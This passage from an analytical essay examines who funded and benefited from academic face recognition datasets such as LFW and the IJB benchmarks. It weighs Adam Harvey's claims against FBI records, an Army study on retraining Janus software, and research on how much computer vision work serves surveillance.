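Harvey's essay also states that LFW "later received funding" from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). His source, *People-LDA* (Jain, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2007), acknowledges both agencies' support for the work in that paper, not for LFW.

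Jain and colleagues built software that sorts news photographs by person, using both the faces and the captions. They tested it on 25 people from "Faces in the wild", an older collection that other researchers had gathered from news articles. LFW's creators later started from the same collection, corrected the names and removed duplicates, which may explain the confusion.

The timing doesn't fit either, because *People-LDA* appeared in 2007, the same year as LFW, and so can't show that the dataset received money later. On LFW's home page, Huang and colleagues credit only an NSF award for building it. In *People-LDA*, Jain and colleagues credit the same award along with the CIA and the NSA, and Erik Learned-Miller co-wrote both papers. This connects the agencies to a researcher behind LFW and to closely related work, but not to the dataset.

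Harvey could have made a sounder claim from the 2016 survey, in which Learned-Miller, Huang and their co-authors acknowledge IARPA's support. The survey shows that some of LFW's creators received intelligence funding, though for research on the benchmark nine years after they released it.

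## Who used the datasets and the research, and who benefits

Funding acknowledgements identify who paid for a dataset, but Harvey also wants to know who gained from it. His argument runs through several of his works and has four steps:

1. Academics collect faces without permission and give them away, which spares companies and agencies the cost of finding people and asking them.
2. American intelligence and military agencies fund some of this work and get better face recognition in return.
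3. Foreign militaries and surveillance companies can obtain the same datasets, so they gain too.
4. The people in the photographs gain nothing and bear the risk.

David Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the Financial Times, speaking of the data, that "no firm has to pay to collect it, everyone gets it for free". Harvey also objected to "taking other people's data and then repurposing it" in a talk covered in Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*. He added that more accurate and less biased software would still create a "power asymmetry".

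### How Harvey traces a dataset's users

Harvey identifies a dataset's users by starting with the paper that introduced it and finding later papers that cite it through the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. In his 2020 essay, he says a single dataset can have hundreds or thousands of these papers. He checks them by hand and keeps those whose authors would have needed to download the images to train or test a system. He leaves out papers that only mention the dataset, borrow a method from its makers or use a network that somebody else trained on it.

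He then maps the remaining papers by the institutions their authors list, and rereads them to see what kinds of organization are involved. He admits that this relies on authors reporting their affiliations correctly, so each point on the map marks a confirmed use at an approximate location. On their page about IJB-C, Harvey and LaPlace call the result an "estimated overview".

Harvey does not count the use of pre-trained networks as use of a dataset, which makes each point more reliable but hides much of a dataset's influence. For example, the Colorado team's competition entry used a network trained on VGG Face, but Harvey would not count the team as users of the dataset on that evidence alone.

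Citation tracing also misses anyone who doesn't publish. According to Harvey's essay, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill made a public records request about MegaFace and found that its users included the Turkish and Danish police, the American defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the founder of the face recognition company Clearview AI. Police forces rarely write computer vision papers, so Harvey would probably never have found them through citations. Researchers had to apply for the IJB datasets too, so NIST may hold a similar list of users.

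### Foreign companies and militaries

Working with Harvey, the Financial Times found that academics in 21 countries, including China, Russia, Israel and Turkey, had cited the IJB datasets, though a paper can cite a dataset without using it. The newspaper also reported that two companies had used the datasets. SenseTime sells face recognition to the Chinese police, and the Japanese company NEC supplies law enforcement agencies in the United States, Britain and India.

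The benefit to the companies is less clear. IJB-A is far too small to train a commercial system. A company could use it to compare its software with a competitor's and publish the result, which is a commercial benefit, but a smaller one than free training data.

The newspaper also wrote that China's National University of Defense Technology, which the country's top military body controls, had "scraped" the images. Its evidence shows only that one of the university's academics collaborated in 2018 on a project that used IJB-A among other datasets. The researchers listed "person re-identification", which means following someone from one camera to another, among the project's applications. Even one case is awkward for IARPA, which wanted an advantage over foreign adversaries but had paid for a benchmark that a researcher at a Chinese military university could use.

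Harvey's strongest evidence of foreign use concerns Duke University's surveillance video dataset, which was not a Janus benchmark. He found more than 100 papers that used it, and more than twice as many citations from China as from the United States. The users included the companies SenseTime and SenseNets. Harvey writes that both have provided technology for monitoring the Uighurs, a Muslim minority in China.

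But Chinese researchers produced 56% of the English-language papers on person re-identification between 2015 and 2019, according to *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022). A dataset made for that task would therefore attract many Chinese users wherever it came from. Harvey said in his talk that a 2019 computer vision event replaced the Duke dataset with one collected in China. The citations show that surveillance companies used American data, but they don't show that the companies depended on it.

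The Colorado students' photographs spread much less. In *UnConstrained College Students Dataset*, Harvey reports at least four papers that used them. The users included Beihang University, which he describes as doing research for China's military, and Vision Semantics, a company that lists the UK Ministry of Defence as a project partner. The small number of papers fits Boult's account that researchers needed approval to receive the dataset. Even if Beihang does research for the military, not every paper by its staff is necessarily military research.

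### What the FBI documents revealed

Academic papers rarely record what an agency did with the results, so the best evidence about American agencies comes from government records. In January 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration for documents on face surveillance. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *ACLU v. Department of Justice* (2019), both agencies acknowledged the request but produced no documents. The ACLU sued that October. It eventually obtained thousands of pages, many of them about Janus, and shared them with the Washington Post, which reported on them in 2023.

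Slashdot's *FBI, Pentagon Helped Research Facial Recognition for Street Cameras, Drones* reproduces much of the Post's report. FBI scientists and Defense Department officials worked closely with academics on software for "truly unconstrained face imagery" from cameras in places such as subway stations and street corners. In 2017 researchers paid dozens of volunteers to act out scenes at a Defense Department training site built to resemble a hospital, a subway station, a market and a school. The researchers collected thousands of videos and images, some from a drone.

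Gizmodo's headline, *The FBI Tested Facial Recognition Software on Americans for Years*, suggests something more sinister than this test with paid volunteers. Gizmodo also mentions a drone flying over a marketplace, probably the mock one. The test shows that the program could recruit people when it needed surveillance footage, but volunteers might not have been able to replace the 3,531 people in IJB-C, because a staged session can't supply photographs of someone taken years apart.

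The documents also show that government agencies received the results. The improved software became part of Horus, a face search tool, which went to the Pentagon's Combating Terrorism Technical Support Office, an office that helps provide military technology to civilian police forces. In 2022 Homeland Security officials said that at least six federal agencies had been offered Horus, and that their feedback was still helping to refine it. The feedback suggests that some of them at least tried the tool, but neither it nor the offer shows regular use. Techdirt's *FBI, Defense Department Worked Together To Develop Facial Recognition Tech For Drones* goes further and says that the tool "spread to" six agencies.

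Two other reports describe what Homeland Security wanted from a tool called Horus:

- Biometric Update's *Feds want to apply face recognition, data analysis to transnational gangs* covers a request for an application to track gangs around Washington. It had to work with the "Noblis Horus" system, so that immigration officers could identify gang members more easily.
- AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, describes a search for suspected war criminals. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) collected videos and photographs from selected websites and fed them into "ICE's Horus facial recognition engine".

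The name suggests that this is the same Horus. If so, a tool that contains Janus software carries the name of the contractor that compiled the IJB datasets.

According to Techdirt, IARPA told the Post that it focuses on developing the technology rather than on how others apply it. That fairly describes a research funder's job, but IARPA intended the technology for intelligence work from the beginning. One version of the Janus system was trained to recognize faces more than half a mile away. IARPA has continued this line of research with Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), a program that Biometric Update describes as related to Janus.

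### How the Army retrained the Maryland software

The Army Research Laboratory has given the fullest public account of a Janus transition, the handover of research to an agency that will develop or use it. *Accelerating Image Recognition Using High Performance Computing* (Adams, Chellappa and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory adapted software that a team led by the University of Maryland had built for Janus. Rama Chellappa, a co-author of the paper, had written Maryland's final reports on the program. The company MUKH Technologies had improved the software under an exclusive licence, and IARPA partly funded the Army's work.

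The laboratory had access to a Defense Department collection of 24.3 million images of 7.8 million people. Adams and colleagues describe the photographs they examined as mostly clear and staged, with little expression, like driver's licence pictures. The people were mostly men and came from a limited region, which the researchers don't name.

The original software could learn from about 300,000 people at most, because the last layer of the network needs an output for every person during training and a larger layer would not fit in the graphics processors' memory. The laboratory used a technique called Partial FC, which divides the layer among several computers and compares each face with only some of the other people. This cut the training time for 300,000 people from about three weeks to less than two days. The laboratory then trained 45 models, the largest on 17 million images of 2.3 million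 people.

It then compared the new models with an updated version of the Maryland original. One test used IJB-C, and another used Defense Department photographs that the laboratory had held back from training.

| Test | Updated Maryland original | Best retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Defense photographs: right person ranked first | About 96% | Over 99% |
| Defense photographs: true accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.0000001 | 90% | 99% |
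| IJB-C | Generally better | Somewhat worse, but good at very low false accept rates |

Going from 96% to 99% accuracy eliminates about three quarters of the errors. The search test had 98,802 people with two photographs each, one in the gallery and one to search with. The original model would fail to rank the right person first in roughly 3,950 searches, and the best retrained models in fewer than 990.

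The exact figures in the second row are less certain. The test compared about 19.8 million different-person pairs, so a false accept rate of 0.0000001 allows only about two false matches. One or two mislabelled pairs could therefore shift the threshold, and the laboratory had already found labelling errors in the Defense data. Still, the gap between 90% and 99% is wide enough that the retrained models were probably better.

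This study supports the second step of Harvey's argument better than any funding acknowledgement does. A military laboratory took over software that a university had developed with intelligence funding, and the software worked well on military photographs before any retraining. The laboratory also tested its models on an academic dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Still, Adams and colleagues describe a research project and don't report that anyone in the field used the new models.

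IJB-C was valuable because it exposed a weakness in the retrained models. Retraining looked like a clear success when the models were tested only on the Defense photographs, but on IJB-C's more expressive and varied faces they generally did worse than the software they were meant to improve. The laboratory's working explanation is that the Defense photographs lacked expression, though the imbalance in sex and region could also have contributed.

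The Defense Department already had large numbers of faces without help from academics, and other agencies have even bigger collections. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that an app used by immigration agents draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. But the Army's collection lacked variety. Accuracy on IJB-C improved when the laboratory increased its training data from 300,000 people to 1 million, but adding more people after that helped much less. Adams and colleagues expect that more varied training images would allow the new models to match or outperform the original. Photographs from the web have that variety, so a large private collection doesn't remove the incentive to gather them.

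### The case for open datasets

Karl Ricanek, who teaches at the University of North Carolina Wilmington and has made two public face datasets, disagrees with Harvey about who poses the greater danger. "I'm not worried about government, I'm worried about Google and Facebook," he told the Financial Times. He argued that these companies know more about citizens than governments do and that the public can't influence the companies' leaders, while the government "at least has a good mission". Other researchers told the newspaper that without shared datasets, only such companies would have the best software.

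The ACLU's experience partly supports his point about influence, because the public had a legal right to ask the FBI for its records, which it doesn't have with Google. But the ACLU had to sue, and the documents became public only after Janus had ended. The exclusive licence on the Maryland software also weakens the case for openness, because it put work that began with public money and public datasets under one company's control.

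Researchers also point to medical and safety uses, such as scanning faces for signs of dementia or type 2 diabetes, or detecting drowsy drivers. These uses could be valuable, but they don't require identifying people, which is the main ability the IJB benchmarks test.

Child protection is a much better example. FedScoop reported on a Homeland Security project that tested face recognition programs on seized images of child exploitation. The department said that the Janus algorithms were "outperforming all other algorithms" on this difficult material. The project aimed to build the best algorithm into free tools for law enforcement. This is a direct benefit of Janus research. Its intended beneficiaries include abused children as well as the agencies, and Harvey's four steps omit people like those children.

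Erik Learned-Miller, one of the creators of LFW, had doubts while he was involved in Janus. He told the Post, as quoted by Gizmodo, that one question was always in the back of his mind: "What does the intelligence community really want to do with this stuff?" One of the academics said that federal agents tried to distinguish between what they would use at home and what they would use abroad. If a leading researcher in the program was unsure what its sponsors wanted, other academics' good intentions are weak evidence of how agencies would use their work, though Learned-Miller's remark doesn't reveal any misuse.

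The fourth step, about risk, has the least direct evidence. Nobody has shown that an agency tracked or arrested a person because their face was in an IJB dataset. Testing software on someone's photograph doesn't put that person on a watchlist, although IJB-C's list of names would make it easy to create one. The Financial Times describes the repression of Uighurs in Xinjiang, where face recognition has played a significant role, but the people repressed there are mostly not the people in the photographs. Harvey's claim that people unknowingly took part in experiments is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone being harmed later.

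### How much computer vision research serves surveillance

In 2025 Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a much wider study in *Nature*. They examined more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, and that in a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans.

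The researchers read the sample by hand. For the rest, they used software to search for surveillance words from a list they had drawn up, according to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covered an earlier version of the study. Birhane said in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that they had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the view that only a small part of the field is harmful.

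That conclusion depends on a broad definition of extracting data about humans, which includes detecting pedestrians so that a driverless car can avoid them. Luca Soldaini, a co-author, defended the definition to 404 Media by pointing out that such cars record people without their consent and that police have requested the footage. His example shows how a safety feature can become a surveillance tool, but not that most such research is used that way. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, which would also grow if the conference accepted more of them.

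Acharya and colleagues had earlier used a much narrower definition and reached a very different figure, 5.5%. They searched titles and abstracts for six tasks, including face recognition, person re-identification and crowd counting, and found at least one in about 14,000 of some 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They left out general methods such as object detection, which can be used for surveillance and many other purposes, and called their count conservative.

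Face recognition counts as surveillance under either definition, so the choice between 5.5% and 90% hardly affects Harvey's case, though it matters for computer vision as a whole. Acharya and colleagues found that face recognition was the most common surveillance task, with over a thousand papers in 2019. The patents are further evidence that academic vision research reaches people developing surveillance technology. But a patent can cite a paper without anyone building the invention, so patent citations are weaker evidence of use than Horus or the Army's tests.
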